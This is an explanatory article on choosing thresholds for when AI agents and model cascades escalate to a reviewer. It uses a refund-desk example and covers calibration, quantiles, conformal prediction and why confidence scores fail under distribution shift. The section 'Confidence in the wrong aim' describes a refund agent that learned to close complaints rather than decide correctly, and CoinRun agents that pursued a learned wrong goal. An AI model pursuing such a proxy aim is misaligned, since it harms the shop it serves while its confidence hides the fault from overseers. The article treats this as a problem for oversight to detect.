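If a threshold accepts 300 past refund requests and the agent was right on all of them, the agent's true error rate on such requests could still be close to 1%. At 1%, the chance of 300 right decisions in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Higher error rates make such a run even less likely, so 1% is roughly the highest plausible rate. If the shop accepts 800 requests a day, a 1% error rate would mean eight wrong decisions a day, costing $320. As a rule of thumb, n cases without a mistake rule out error rates above about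 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such cases.

Sweeping makes the problem worse because it favours thresholds that had few errors on the calibration set by chance. If a threshold's true error rate is 7%, a sample of 100 accepted cases will contain five or fewer mistakes about 29% of the time, few enough to meet a 5% target. Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that at least one will meet the target by chance.

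Li and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a threshold that loses no more than two points of accuracy relative to GPT-6. The simple rule looks only at the measured loss. The cautious rule allows for sampling error and accepts a threshold only if

d − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02.

Here d is the cascade's accuracy minus GPT-6's on the labelled items, s is the standard deviation of that difference across items, and n is the number of items. On 100 labelled pairs from one workload, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points of accuracy, so it passed the simple rule. Under the cautious rule, the loss could plausibly be as large as 4.3 points, so the threshold had to be raised to 0.95.

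The researchers tested how often each rule fails by choosing thresholds on 2,000 random samples of labelled pairs and checking them on the remaining pairs. The simple rule's threshold lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of samples, however many labels it used. Among thresholds whose measured loss is within the limit, this rule picks the one that calls the reviewer least, so the true loss is often just over the limit. With 96 labels, the cautious rule failed in about 5% of samples, and in 0.6% when RewardBench and JudgeBench each had their own threshold.

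Separate thresholds help because a pooled sample can hide a failure on one type of work. In the stricter test, the simple rule gave a threshold of 0.7 for a different reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol. That cascade scored 0.8 points higher than its reviewer on RewardBench but 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs.

Li and colleagues tried the cautious rule live on two new workloads. The rule used 100 labelled pairs from each to choose thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. On 570 other pairs, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, while JEV alone was right on 76.1%. But the cascade had to escalate 74% of the pairs to do so, and it saved only a quarter of the fee.

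### Escalating a fixed share

A shop with 200 review slots may care more about the number of reviews than about an accuracy target. It can use a quantile of past scores as its threshold:

1. Run the agent on past cases and record its scores.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the share of cases to escalate, such as 15%.
4. Set the threshold just above the score at that position. With 1,000 past scores, this is the 150th lowest.

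In the refund example, the result is again 0.85. The procedure needs no labels, so the shop can easily repeat it every week. It assumes new scores have the same distribution as the old ones, and it controls only the number of reviews. If the agent becomes less accurate while its scores stay the same, the shop reviews as many requests as before and lets more mistakes through.

The quantile also fixes the share of requests that are escalated, but staff can handle only a certain number of reviews a day. If the threshold escalates an average of 20% of requests, about half of all days with 1,000 requests will bring more than 200 reviews. To stay within 200 on nearly all of those days, the shop should aim for about 17.5%, or 175 reviews, which leaves room for about 25 more from random variation. On a sale day with 1,400 requests, even 17.5% would mean 245 reviews.

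Robotics researchers used this method before language-model agents became common. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque et al., 2021) lets the designer choose how often a robot in training should ask a person to take over. The robot then sets its thresholds at the matching quantiles of two scores from situations it has already met. One score measures how unfamiliar the situation is, and the other measures how likely the robot is to fail.

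### Quantiles for agents that take many steps

If an agent checks its score at every step and one doubtful step is enough to hand over the whole task, the threshold should be set using one score per task. Suppose a refund takes ten steps and the threshold is set to catch the most doubtful 5% of steps. If the scores at different steps are independent, about 40% of refunds (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will contain at least one such step. To hand over 5% of refunds, the shop has to take the most doubtful score from each past refund and set the threshold to catch the most doubtful 5% of those scores.

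Wang and colleagues used data to set thresholds for their computer-use agent. Their score rises with doubt, so they used each task's maximum. They aimed to hand over half of all tasks, with 25% handed over at a check before the agent acts and a third of the rest at later steps. They set the thresholds on 99 reference tasks, then tested four small models on 262 new ones. The share of tasks handed over ranged from 43% to 64%, partly because the researchers refitted the score after fixing the thresholds, which slightly changed its scale. The new tasks may also have differed from the reference tasks. Even so, choosing tasks by score gave success rates about 7 to 12 percentage points higher than handing over the same share at random.

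The reference scores must come from tasks that engineers did not use to fit the score. In a preliminary check, Wang and colleagues let steps from the same task appear in both the fitting and test data, and the AUROC was 0.997. Steps from one task are so similar that the score partly reflected which task a step came from. When the fitting and test data shared no tasks, the step-by-step score had an AUROC of about 0.6 on the two models they report.

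The right quantile also depends on what happens after escalation. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) use the large model for a single step and then return control to the small one. A task can therefore escalate several times, so they count every step above the threshold instead of taking the task's maximum score. They ran a small model alone on 100 household tasks in a text-based simulator, then chose the threshold that would have called the large model an average of five times per task.

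In use, the average was only 2.9 to 3.7 calls. That is 26% to 43% below the target, though the researchers call the gap slight. They explain that the large model's interventions change the scores that follow. On a failing task, the small model becomes more uncertain as it goes further wrong. One good step from the large model can put the task back on course and prevent the uncertain steps that would have followed.

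Changed scores are probably not the whole explanation. Piatrashyn and colleagues also tested calling the large model at random, with a fixed probability at each step. These calls didn't depend on the scores, but they too averaged only 2.7 to 3.7 per task. Tasks probably ended sooner because the two models succeeded more often together, which left fewer steps for escalation.

Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest correcting the threshold during a trial run with the large model switched on. Adding GPT-5.2 to the small model Qwen3-80B raised its success rate from 68.3% to 80.8%, even with fewer calls than planned. Calling GPT-5.2 at random raised the rate to 77.0%, and GPT-5.2 alone achieved 78.3%.

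### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Yuan and colleagues used to decide when their robot should ask a question, sets a cutoff for individual answers. It produces a set of plausible answers for each case:

1. Give every possible answer a misfit score, such as 1 minus the probability the agent assigns to it.
2. For each of n calibration cases, record the misfit of the right answer.
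3. Choose an error level α, the share of cases in which the set may leave out the right answer.
4. Sort the recorded misfits and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and an error level of 10%, this is the 90th smallest.
5. For a new case, keep every answer whose misfit is no higher than this cutoff.
6. If one answer remains, accept it. Otherwise, escalate.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new case is like the 99 recorded cases, the misfit of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the misfits are ranked from lowest to highest. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right answer stays in the set. This holds even if the agent's probabilities are badly calibrated.

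Suppose the refund desk's cutoff is 0.75, so it keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.25. For the late parcel, the agent gave a full refund 0.60 and the other two answers 0.20 each. Only the full refund remains, so the shop pays it. For the scratched lamp, the probabilities were 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, so both a full and a partial refund remain and the case goes to a reviewer. A confidence threshold would treat the two requests alike, because the highest probability is 0.60 in both. If there were only two possible answers, the conformal rule would match a confidence threshold of 0.75.

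### A robot that asks for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. For example, a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model proposes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the robot asks the person to choose unless conformal prediction leaves exactly one option.

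The basic guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so the true success rate for a particular set can fall below the target. With 99 calibration cases and an error level of 10%, 95% of calibration sets give a true success rate between about 83% and 95%. Ren and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the one set they had, so they used 400 labelled cases and a stricter error level. This gave them a 99% chance of drawing a set that met the target. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating for about 89%.

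For tasks with several steps, they recorded the lowest probability the model gave to the right action at any step, so a single step represents the whole task, as with Wang and colleagues' maximum. The guarantee then applies to complete tasks, even though each action affects what the robot sees next.

In one experiment, a robot arm using KnowNo sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It chose the right plan in 76% of 50 trials and completed the task in 74%, compared with 38% without help. A simpler method added up the options' probabilities until they reached a fixed total. When Ren and colleagues tuned this method to the same planning success, the robot asked for help on 72% of steps, compared with 58% under KnowNo. Even with KnowNo, the robot asked at least once in 92% of trials, so a person could rarely leave it alone.

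A second robot worked in an office kitchen with a target of 85%. It chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out the action, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The guarantee also assumes that people always answer correctly. If reviewers at a refund desk got 5% of cases wrong, their mistakes would add to those the error level allows.

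A worse language model makes the robot ask for help more often. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the options labelled D and E over A and B. In a test without the physical robot, KnowNo with GPT-3.5 still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help on 86% of tasks, compared with 67% for the main model.

### Conformal sets in a language-model cascade

*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) applies the same rule to a small and a large language model, but calculates misfit from repeated samples instead of token probabilities. The small model answers a multiple-choice question 16 times, and an answer's misfit is the share of runs that gave a different answer. If A comes up ten times, B four times, and C and D once each, the misfits are 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. A cutoff of 0.5 leaves only A, so the system accepts it. A cutoff of 0.8 leaves both A and B, so the question goes to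 the large model.

Dou and colleagues tested four families of models on 18 benchmarks, giving 72 combinations. The conformal cascade was more accurate than the best simpler rule, such as a threshold on how often the runs agreed, in 49 combinations, tied in 6 and was less accurate in 17. Its accuracy ranged from 4.6 points higher to 4.5 points lower. They chose the best settings for both approaches using the test questions, so the comparison doesn't show how well either would do with settings chosen in advance.

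At an error level of 10%, the share of questions that the small Llama model kept ranged from 95.6% on a reading test to zero on two difficult benchmarks. The share can fall to zero because a right answer that never appears in the 16 runs has the highest possible misfit, 1. If the right answer is missing for more than about 10% of the calibration questions, the cutoff also becomes 1, so the system can't remove any answers and escalates every question.

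A cascade costs more than using the large model alone if the small model keeps too few questions. The large model costs 2.7 times as much as the small one, so the small one has to keep more than 1/2.7, or 37%, of questions for the cascade to cost less. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it kept 31.3%. Counting one call to the small model as 1, the cascade cost 2.86 per question, against 2.70 for the large model alone. The cascade's accuracy was 75.1%, against 74.8% for the large model.

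Adding models to a cascade also weakens the guarantee, because each model's set may leave out the right answer. If engineers calibrate two models at an error level of 10% each, the proven limit for the whole cascade is 20%. A team that needs an overall limit of 10% has to calibrate each model at 5%, which usually means more escalation. In practice, the rate at which the Llama cascade's sets left out the right answer was within two points of 10% on six of the eight benchmarks reported. On the other two, the rates were 13.0% and 12.4%.

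### Errors among accepted cases

A conformal guarantee limits how often the set leaves out the right answer across all cases, including those the system escalates. The shop cares more about the error rate among the decisions it accepts, which can be much higher. With an error level of 10%, the sets may leave out the right answer on 100 of 1,000 requests. If the shop accepts 400 requests and all 100 misses are among them, 25% of the accepted decisions are wrong.

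That is the worst case, but misses tend to occur in small sets. At the refund desk, a set containing all three answers can't miss, so every miss comes from a smaller set, and the shop accepts only sets of one. Lowering the error level to 2% would limit errors among 400 accepted requests to 5%. But it would also raise the cutoff and leave more answers in each set, so the shop would probably accept fewer than 400. If the shop mainly cares about errors among accepted decisions, it can measure them directly with a sweep and allow for sampling error.

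An average can also hide differences between types of request. Suppose four fifths of requests are ordinary returns and the rest are gifts. If the sets miss 5% of ordinary returns and 30% of gifts, the overall miss rate is still 10%. Dou and colleagues warn that their guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups, and cite proofs that no method can guarantee the rate for every individual input without further assumptions. The shop can calibrate gifts separately if it has enough labelled examples of them.

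### Exchangeability

The counting argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If the 99 old requests and the new one were shuffled together, their contents would not help identify the new one. Random draws from an unchanging population meet this condition. Dou and colleagues meet it in their tests by randomly splitting each benchmark into calibration and test questions.

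At the refund desk, 99 requests from autumn and one from January are probably not exchangeable. The January request is more likely to be for a gift, and so to have a high misfit. Suppose the right answer's misfit exceeds the autumn cutoff on 20% of January requests. The sets then omit the right answer at twice the chosen error level, and the shop can't measure the change without labelling new cases.

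The way a shop collects labels can break exchangeability even when its customers stay the same. If it labels only the requests that staff have reviewed, its calibration set contains mostly doubtful cases, while the agent handles every kind. The calibration cases should therefore be a random sample of all requests.

A threshold sweep also needs past cases that resemble future ones. Some conformal methods adjust the cutoff as conditions change, but the basic version keeps using a cutoff set on autumn data in January, even if the cases have changed.

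## Why confidence misleads on unfamiliar inputs

A threshold tuned in autumn can fail in January even if the agent's software hasn't changed. This can happen in four ways. The agent may become less accurate at a given score, or more confident as inputs get further from its training data. The change may leave no trace in the model's internal state, so no score can reflect it. Or the agent may be justifiably confident that its action will achieve something the shop doesn't want.

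### The same score with a different meaning

Suppose 200 of the refund desk's 1,000 daily requests score 0.95, and the agent is right on 95% of them. Acting on one costs an average of $2 and reviewing it costs $6, so the shop should leave these requests to the agent. Customers then learn which wording gets a refund, and false claims start to read like honest ones. The agent is now right on only 70% of the requests it scores at 0.95. Acting on one costs an average of $12, twice the cost of review, but the system escalates none of them because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.85.

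A confidence score is calibrated for a particular population of requests, so a calibration curve fitted to autumn requests can't correct the scores for customers who first wrote in after autumn.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large test of this problem in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs, then tested them on copies with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Temperature scaling, fitted to undistorted photographs, cut the median calibration error across the distorted sets from 0.127 to 0.049, but the error was still at least 0.180 on the worst quarter of those sets. An ensemble of ten networks did better, with a median error of 0.037 and at least 0.110 on the worst quarter. On advertising data in which they had randomly replaced some of the categories, temperature scaling raised the median error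 from 0.097 to 0.113.

Language models have the same problem. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to state calibrated confidence on mathematics problems, then tested it on three other kinds of question.

| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 |
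| TriviaQA (trivia) | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA (difficult factual questions) | 4.9% | 0.399 | 0.673 |

The model was about equally accurate on science and trivia, but its calibration error was more than four times as large on trivia. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the scores are still calibrated. The scores ranked correct answers above wrong ones better on trivia than on mathematics, even though they were less well calibrated. Escalating a fixed share of trivia answers, starting with the lowest scores, would therefore have worked well, but a threshold calculated from costs would have been wrong.

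The model was less confident on SimpleQA than on mathematics, but its accuracy fell much further than its confidence. Its average stated confidence was about 0.8 on mathematics and, given the calibration error, at most 0.45 on SimpleQA. Finlay and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded only for right answers. It answered 5.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly with a calibration error of 0.942, so its stated confidence averaged at least 0.89.

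The same token probability can also mean different things on different datasets. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a calibration method that relied on token probabilities. The method was well calibrated on data like its calibration set, but it did worse than the raw token probabilities when the area of mathematics changed. The paper suggests that the relation between a model's token probabilities and how often its answers agree varies between datasets.

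### Growing certainty far from the training data

Some networks become more confident as an input moves away from everything in their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The proof has four steps:

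1. Each unit is either on or off. While no unit switches, every class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The switches therefore divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula.
2. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α traces a straight ray away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't come back to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
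3. In that last region, the score of class k is f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k holds the weights for that class and a_k is its constant. The gap between the top class and each of the others therefore ends up growing in proportion to α.
4. The network converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives the top class a probability of 1/(1 + Σe^(−gap)), where the sum runs over the other classes. As the gaps grow, the sum shrinks to zero and the top probability tends to 1.

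For example, suppose the scores of two possible answers differ by 0.4α. The top probability is 0.60 when α is 1, 0.88 when α is 5 and 0.98 when α is 10. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 halves the gap, so the input has to be twice as far away to reach the same confidence, but confidence still approaches 1 as α grows.

The result requires a piecewise linear network, such as a ReLU network. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights in the last region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The result holds in almost every direction but not all, because two classes can tie for the steepest rise along a few exceptional rays. The inputs must also be able to grow without limit.

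That last condition rules out ordinary images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues tested the effect by multiplying random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median multiplier was 8.1, and most of the results were no longer valid images. When they forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images.

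Unfamiliar pictures of real things had a milder effect. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.949 on the kind of photographs it was trained on and 0.800 on house numbers, although none of its ten possible answers is right for a house number. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. Confidence is least useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs when they resemble the training data. For a network trained on handwritten digits, a threshold set the same way would have accepted 0.3% of greyscale photographs, but 37% of pictures from EMNIST, a similar collection that includes handwritten letters.

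The theorem doesn't cover language models, because text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and can't be scaled up like a number, and because language models contain operations that aren't piecewise linear. At the refund desk, it would be more relevant to a small ReLU classifier that takes the order value as a raw number. If past orders were all below $500 and one arrives for $50,000, the same argument applies to that number, as long as order value affects the class scores differently. The classifier may then assign near-total confidence to its prediction for an order unlike any in its training data.

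### Changes the model does not represent

The shop's order records include a warehouse code that never mattered to past decisions, so the agent's network learned to ignore it. Then a new warehouse starts handling final-sale goods, which customers can't return. A request for final-sale headphones differs from a familiar headphone request only in its warehouse code, so the network computes identical internal values for both.

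Any score computed from those values is the same for both requests. If h(x) is everything the network computes for request x, and h(x) = h(x′), then g(h(x)) = g(h(x′)) for any score g. This applies to the highest probability, entropy, the output of a classifier trained on activations, and the distance from past cases. Repeated sampling doesn't help, because both requests have the same distribution of answers. An ensemble would help only if some of its members had learned to use the code.

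The argument is weaker if the network records the code but doesn't use it in its decision. A classifier on the network's activations could then learn to recognise final-sale requests once the shop had labelled some. The shortened return window is a harder case because it isn't in the agent's input.

A mathematical conjecture reads the same before and after someone publishes a proof, so checking whether it is still open requires a search of recent papers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of resolving. Five of the conjectures it described as open had already been resolved in outside work.

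A model can also rely on a feature that usually goes with the one that matters. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six language models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The teenager had written the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old had joked about hockey tickets. Models that treated formal writing as a sign of age matched the answers incorrectly. DeepSeek V4 got 23% of its matches right, while guessing would get a third, and its average confidence was 88%. Five of the six models were not right more often when they were more confident.

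Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly with an average confidence of 67%, so the answers contained useful clues. Adding one sentence that asked the models to consider that writers may adapt their style to their audience raised another model's accuracy by 21 percentage points. The three weakest models showed no detectable improvement. Lee used only three answers and chose them because they went against the stereotype, so the test shows how this failure works but not how common it is.

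### Confidence in the wrong aim

A confidence score can accurately estimate something other than whether a decision is right. Suppose the shop trained its agent on decisions that ended with the customer closing the complaint. In the past, those decisions were nearly always the right ones. The agent's score of 0.97 for a full refund then estimates the chance that the refund will close the complaint.

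When false claims become more common, paying still closes 97% of these complaints, because dishonest customers are happy to be paid. The score is therefore perfectly calibrated for the aim the agent learned, which is closing complaints. But if only 60% of the payments are now right, mistakes cost the shop an average of $16 per payment, and the score doesn't flag any of the payments for escalation.

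An agent that misreads a delivery date is still trying to apply the refund rules, and would decide correctly if it read the date properly. Running it again, letting it reason for longer or using a larger model may expose the mistake or at least lower its confidence. None of these helps when the agent is trying to close the complaint instead of applying the rules. If run ten times, it will favour payment each time, and a more capable agent will predict even more accurately that payment closes the complaint.

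Past cases may not reveal the problem either. If the decision that closed the complaint was also the right one in every past case, an agent that aims to close complaints would have the same accuracy and scores as one that aims to decide correctly. To tell the two agents apart, the shop needs test cases in which these aims conflict, such as a false claim from a customer who would drop the complaint if paid, and a person to decide the right answer.

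Khaitan and colleagues ran into a small version of this. GPT-5.6 gave correct answers to two conjectures as the researchers had worded them, but the wording left out intended conditions. In one case, it allowed a constant to be zero, so an equation imposed no real restriction. Computer-checked proofs confirmed both answers, so high confidence in them would have been justified, yet neither solved the intended problem. The fault was in the wording and not in anything the model had learned, but a confidence score would have missed it for the same reason. In the video game CoinRun, agents trained to collect a coin at the end of each level kept running to the end after researchers moved the coin. They had learned the wrong aim and also failed to respond to the coin's new position.

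### Why the damage collects in accepted cases

At a threshold of 0.85, the refund desk already accepts 48 of the agent's mistakes a day. When accuracy on the 200 requests scored at 0.95 falls from 95% to 70%, the agent's mistakes on them rise from 10 to 60. The desk accepts all 50 extra mistakes because their scores are above the threshold, and they cost the shop $2,000 a day.

Staff see the same 150 doubtful requests as before, so they have no reason to suspect a problem. The desk also has 50 spare review slots a day. Reviewing the affected requests would save an average of $6 per request, but the scores don't show which requests are affected.

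A threshold removes the mistakes that come with low scores, so the remaining mistakes are the ones the agent was confident about. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that a language model's overconfidence was concentrated at medium and high confidence, and that temperature scaling only partly corrected it. A threshold is most likely to accept answers in that range.

Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes that the classifiers had no way to name. Even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the sequences it scored at 0.9 confidence or above. On familiar bacteria alone, the classifiers were right about 80% of the time with no threshold. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) gradually degraded images and found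 that escalation can also become rarer as accuracy falls.

### When confidence does fall

There is, however, good evidence that models usually become less confident on unfamiliar inputs and that stronger models are better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models' stated confidence on these questions was roughly 25%, which is appropriate for a pure guess among four options.

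The study measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and guessing with 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. But five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent small model, at 0.367.

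Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions, such as the one about a kiosk, but severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling particular words from well-known books. The kiosk question is obviously unanswerable, while a question about a famous book looks like something a model should know. The fraudulent refund requests are more like the book question, because they also look like something the model should be able to handle.

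In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) measured how far confidence falls as a task gets harder. They asked 11 models to predict a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables gave the true probabilities. When the range narrowed from 20 years to one, the models' average confidence fell from 80.5% to 34.2%, but the true probability fell further, from 92.0% to 9.6%.

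Models designed to reason at length were much better calibrated on this test, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found inflated confidence among models tested in June 2026 when they judged whether portraits were real or AI-generated. The best models released by July were better calibrated.

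Good calibration on one kind of work doesn't guarantee it on another, even for the strongest models. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) found Claude Opus 4.6 almost perfectly calibrated on chemistry questions, with 83.8% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.838. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had tied with Opus on ConfidenceBench, gave confidence scores bunched near the maximum. Opus did far worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. According to Scale AI's February 2026 figures, cited in the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, it answered 34% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 46%, which Scale Labs calculates from the model's stated confidence.

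Some of that error may come from the answer key, since one investigation suggested that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. Scale's measure also gives extra weight to large gaps, so it isn't directly comparable with the chemistry result. These questions are harder as well as different, but a refund desk can also face cases that are both, and a threshold that suited the easier work would accept too many mistakes on the harder work.

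GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was just as overconfident about the conjectures, even though it had chosen them itself. After Khaitan and colleagues excluded the problems that were already solved or badly worded, 87 remained. The model estimated its chance of resolving each one at 61.7% on average, but resolved nine (10.3%). It resolved three of the eight it had rated between 80% and 89%.

The model's ratings still helped pick out the easier problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 would have done well to choose the top-rated ones, but would have been wrong to expect to solve most of them.

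## What distribution shift does to the whole system

A cascade needs a good confidence score, a threshold that suits the current cases, a reviewer who can correct mistakes, and enough of the reviewer's time. A change in the cases can undermine any of these, and at the refund desk it can cause four kinds of failure.

| Failure | Example | What the manager notices |
|---|---|---|
| Too few escalations | False claims now read like honest ones and score 0.95 | The usual number of reviews, or fewer |
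| Too many escalations | A new web form lowers scores on requests the agent still gets right | More reviews, but few extra corrections |
| The reviewer is also wrong | Staff accept the same false claims as the agent | Reviews that confirm the agent's decisions |
| The reviewer is overloaded | 300 cases a day reach staff who can review 200 | A growing backlog |

A fix for one failure can make another worse. Lowering the threshold cuts unnecessary reviews but lets more mistakes through. Hiring more reviewers clears a backlog, but they correct little if they make the same mistakes as the agent.

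### Corrupted pictures

Mitra and colleagues studied how a cascade of image classifiers performs as the pictures get worse. The fast policy was a small network, and the reviewer was a larger one, ResNet-18. Both learned from clean pictures in CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, or CIFAR-100, which has 100. The small network then got extra training to spread out its probabilities when it was wrong. In every test, a picture went to ResNet-18 if the small network's highest probability was below 0.7.

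One set of tests used pictures with 19 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. Another used sequences of 30 frames in which the picture gradually got worse.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade accuracy on clean pictures | 92.2% | 74.4% |
| With weather effects, mildest to strongest | 90% to 75% | 68% to 42% |
| With noise, mildest to strongest | 58% to 38% | 46% to 10% |
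| With gradual changes | 80–85% | 51–59% |
| Escalation rate on clean pictures | 50.5% | 78.7% |
| Escalation rate with gradual changes | 34–39% | 59–62% |

On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the small network alone was right 75.2% of the time and ResNet-18 alone 94.1%. The cascade called ResNet-18 on only half the pictures and was about two points less accurate than ResNet-18 alone.

Noise on CIFAR-10 made the small network's confidence a much worse guide to which pictures needed ResNet-18. At the mildest level, ResNet-18 was right on 84% of pictures and the small network on 67%, so escalation could still have corrected many mistakes. But routing quality, the average gain over random escalation divided by the gain from a perfect choice, fell from 0.686 to about 0.35. A value of 0 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect. Mitra and colleagues estimate that poor routing lost the cascade about 19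 points of accuracy that ResNet-18 could have recovered.

Some of their figures are hard to reconcile. Even at the mildest noise level, the cascade was right on at most 58% of CIFAR-10 images, worse than either network alone. That is unlikely if choosing between them by confidence still beats choosing at random. They also report that the CIFAR-100 cascade produced a tenth of ResNet-18's carbon emissions, although it sent 78.7% of clean images to ResNet-18. The fall in routing quality is therefore better evidence than the exact size of the accuracy loss.

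Severe noise on CIFAR-100 caused a different failure. Both networks classified fewer than 10% of the images correctly, so no threshold could have helped.

As image quality gradually declined, the cascade escalated fewer images. On CIFAR-10, the escalation rate fell by 12 to 17 points and accuracy fell by 7 to 12 points. The cascade's answers also became steadier, changing between frames 67% less often with weather effects and 9% less often with noise. An engineer who watched only for erratic answers or a surge in escalations would have thought the system was working better.

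These networks are tiny by current standards, and Mitra and colleagues tested only one pair on each dataset. Their percentages are a poor guide to how a cascade of language models would behave, since language models also face different kinds of shift. But at any size, a shift that raises scores reduces escalations when the threshold is fixed, and the reviewer stops helping once it is no more accurate than the fast policy.

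Li and colleagues found both problems in much larger models. When the wrong answer in a pair had the more elaborate style, their cheap judge, JEV, was right 76.6% of the time and GPT-6 90.1%, so GPT-6 was still worth consulting. But JEV was wrong on 7.9% of the pairs it judged with at least 0.9 confidence, compared with 1.5% when the better answer had the more elaborate style. On general prose with no reference text, where JEV was near chance, GPT-5.4 was right on only 56.0% of items, so escalating to it would have gained very little.

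### Escalating the wrong cases

A shift can also waste escalations without changing their number. In an experiment with rare classes, for example, Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a small network, ResNet 8, with a larger one, ResNet 56. In the most uneven version of CIFAR-100, 75 of the 100 classes were rare and supplied 23% of the training images but 75% of the test images.

ResNet 56 handled the rare classes better overall, so images from those classes were often worth escalating. A threshold on the small network's confidence often missed them. Diff-01, the learned rule that predicts the reviewer's advantage, found more of them and made the cascade more accurate. Its improvement over the threshold grew as more classes became rare, and there was little or no improvement when no classes were rare.

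The experiment compared the rules at equal escalation rates, so it doesn't show whether a fixed threshold would also have escalated too many or too few pictures. A refund desk that always reviews the 150 lowest-scoring requests keeps its workload steady, but after a shift those may not be the requests where review helps most.

### Correct decisions sent to review

Suppose the shop introduces a new web form that changes how customers word their requests. Every day, 150 requests that would have scored 0.95 now score 0.80, although the agent is still right on 95% of them. The escalation rate rises from 15% to 30%. Each extra review costs $6, compared with $2 for leaving the decision to the agent, so the shop wastes $600 a day even before a backlog forms.

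Moving a threshold from one kind of work to another can have the same effect. *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a router for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Its evidence on thresholds comes from an existing test of text-only agents, in which a model with 7 billion parameters could pass work to one with 139 billion. The small model's scores ranged from 0.93 to 0.97 for simple operations and from 0.83 to 0.90 for tasks that required specific knowledge.

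The usual chatbot threshold of 0.93 sent everything in the lower band to the large model, even though Liu and colleagues report that the small model's answers were correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 raised the share of work that stayed with the small model from 14% to 100%. Liu and colleagues explain that an agent's output is mostly predictable formatting, so the average token probability depends more on the formatting than on the few tokens that contain the decision.

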